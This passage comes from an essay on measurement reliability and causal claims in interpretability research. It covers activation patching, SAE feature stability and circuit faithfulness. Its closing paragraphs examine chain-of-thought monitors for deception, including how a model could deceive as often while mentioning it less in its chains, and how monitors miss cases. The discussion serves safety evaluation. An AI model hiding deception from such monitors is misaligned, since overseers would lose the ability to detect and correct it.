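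Lan and colleagues' main example is activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues patched what seemed to be the right direction for a known feature and obtained the expected change in behaviour. They obtained the same change by activating a direction at right angles to it, so the effect did not show that the model used the first direction. Repeating the first experiment would have reproduced both the effect and the mistake. Lan and colleagues add that several distinct circuits may match a behaviour equally well, in which case researchers could not distinguish between them by collecting more data of the same kind.

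Lin and Liu therefore ask researchers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

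The norm comes from econometrics, where researchers usually explain why their data support a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu don't require any particular theory of causation, and papers that make no causal claims would be exempt. They recognise that the new sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to check the substance of these sections.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. In eight, a measure such as faithfulness or an ablation effect fully or partly replaced an argument for identification. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result does not show how common the problem is.

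A larger audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections, but it is weaker evidence because the two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to show up. The coders agreed in 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at least partly, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but an unclear coding scheme or the lack of full texts could produce the same disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was even lower, at 0.14, which suggests that one coder was more lenient than the other. The number of papers that used a validation measure in place of an argument ranged from 19 to 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. As they point out, though, the case for stating assumptions does not depend on these counts.

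No number of replicates can identify a cause, as the objection says, but reliability still matters because testing an assumption also requires measurement. Suppose a researcher patches a proposed direction and a control direction, and their true effects are 0.40 and 0.20. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.21. The researcher would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the effect is not specific to the proposed direction. With nine times as many replicates, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.07, and most studies would detect the difference. Econometricians likewise report both their assumptions and their standard errors.

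### Matching the evidence to the claim

The decision should arguably set the standard, because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong score may waste an afternoon for a researcher choosing which features to read about first, but if it leads a regulator to approve a dangerous model, the harm may be irreversible. Nunnally also recommended higher reliability when the stakes were higher. People may choose a lenient standard after seeing the result. To prevent this, researchers can state their claim, and the precision it needs, before they measure anything. People may still disagree about how harmful different errors are, and statistics can't settle that.

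For a claim about a single run, the relevant figure is the standard error for that run, which an investigator can estimate by explaining the saved run repeatedly. A reliability coefficient calculated across prompts is of little use here. If the explanation is a chain of thought, the investigator can only repeat the scoring, so they also have to test its key sentences by intervening on them.

A claim that certain features rank highest needs high reliability across every choice meant to be arbitrary, such as the draw of example texts. If reliability is 0.5, a feature that scores two standard deviations above the mean on one draw will score, on average, only one above it on the next. If reliability is 0.9, it will score 1.8 above on average. Researchers studying individual features should therefore select them on one set of texts and report their scores on another. They should also state how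 many features two top-ranked lists share, since reporting the overlap only as a multiple of chance can make a tiny overlap look impressive.

To claim that one method is better than another, researchers need a difference between averages that persists when they change the corpus, the scorer or the trained network. They also need to measure both methods under the same conditions, but they don't need reliable scores for every feature or image. Van der Ben and colleagues obtained different averages for the same SAE design in two experiments. Fuller disclosure might explain why, but no cut-off for feature scores would.

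Claims about circuits vary widely in how much evidence they require. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows that the number of measurements needed to establish a claim grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true score and the threshold. If a circuit counts as faithful above a score of 0.80, confirming a true score of 0.81 takes about 100 times as many measurements as confirming 0.90. Showing that some small circuit is sufficient also takes much less evidence than showing that no smaller one is. The first claim needs one working example, but in a network of ten components, showing that no circuit with fewer than four components is sufficient requires ruling out 175 smaller circuits.

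Safety arguments often depend on these more demanding claims because they need to show that something is absent. Suppose an auditor finds no feature related to deception in three SAEs trained on the same model. In the study of 96 SAEs by Gerasimov and colleagues, features reappeared at an average rate of 75%. If a deception feature had a 75% chance of appearing in each SAE, all three would miss it less than 2% of the time. But about 10% of the features in the study reappeared in at most 5% of the SAEs. If the deception feature had a 5% chance of appearing in each SAE, all three would miss it 86% of the time. The average stability of features is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a particular feature does not exist.

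Developers already use chains of thought as safety evidence. In the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading chains of thought had flagged deception in 2.1% of responses from the new reasoning model, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. Because these rates are averages over many conversations, random errors in judging single chains are a minor concern compared with systematic errors. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, false alarms would account for almost half of the 2.1%. The rate would also fall if the new model deceived users just as often as o3 but mentioned it less often in its chains.

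A claim that deception is rare also depends on how often the monitor misses it. If a monitor that catches every case finds none in 300 randomly chosen responses, the true rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If it catches only half, the limit rises to 2%. Rerunning the monitor on the same chains would not reveal cases it misses every time. To estimate how many it misses, the developer would have to test it on responses already known to be deceptive, including some whose chains never mention the deception.
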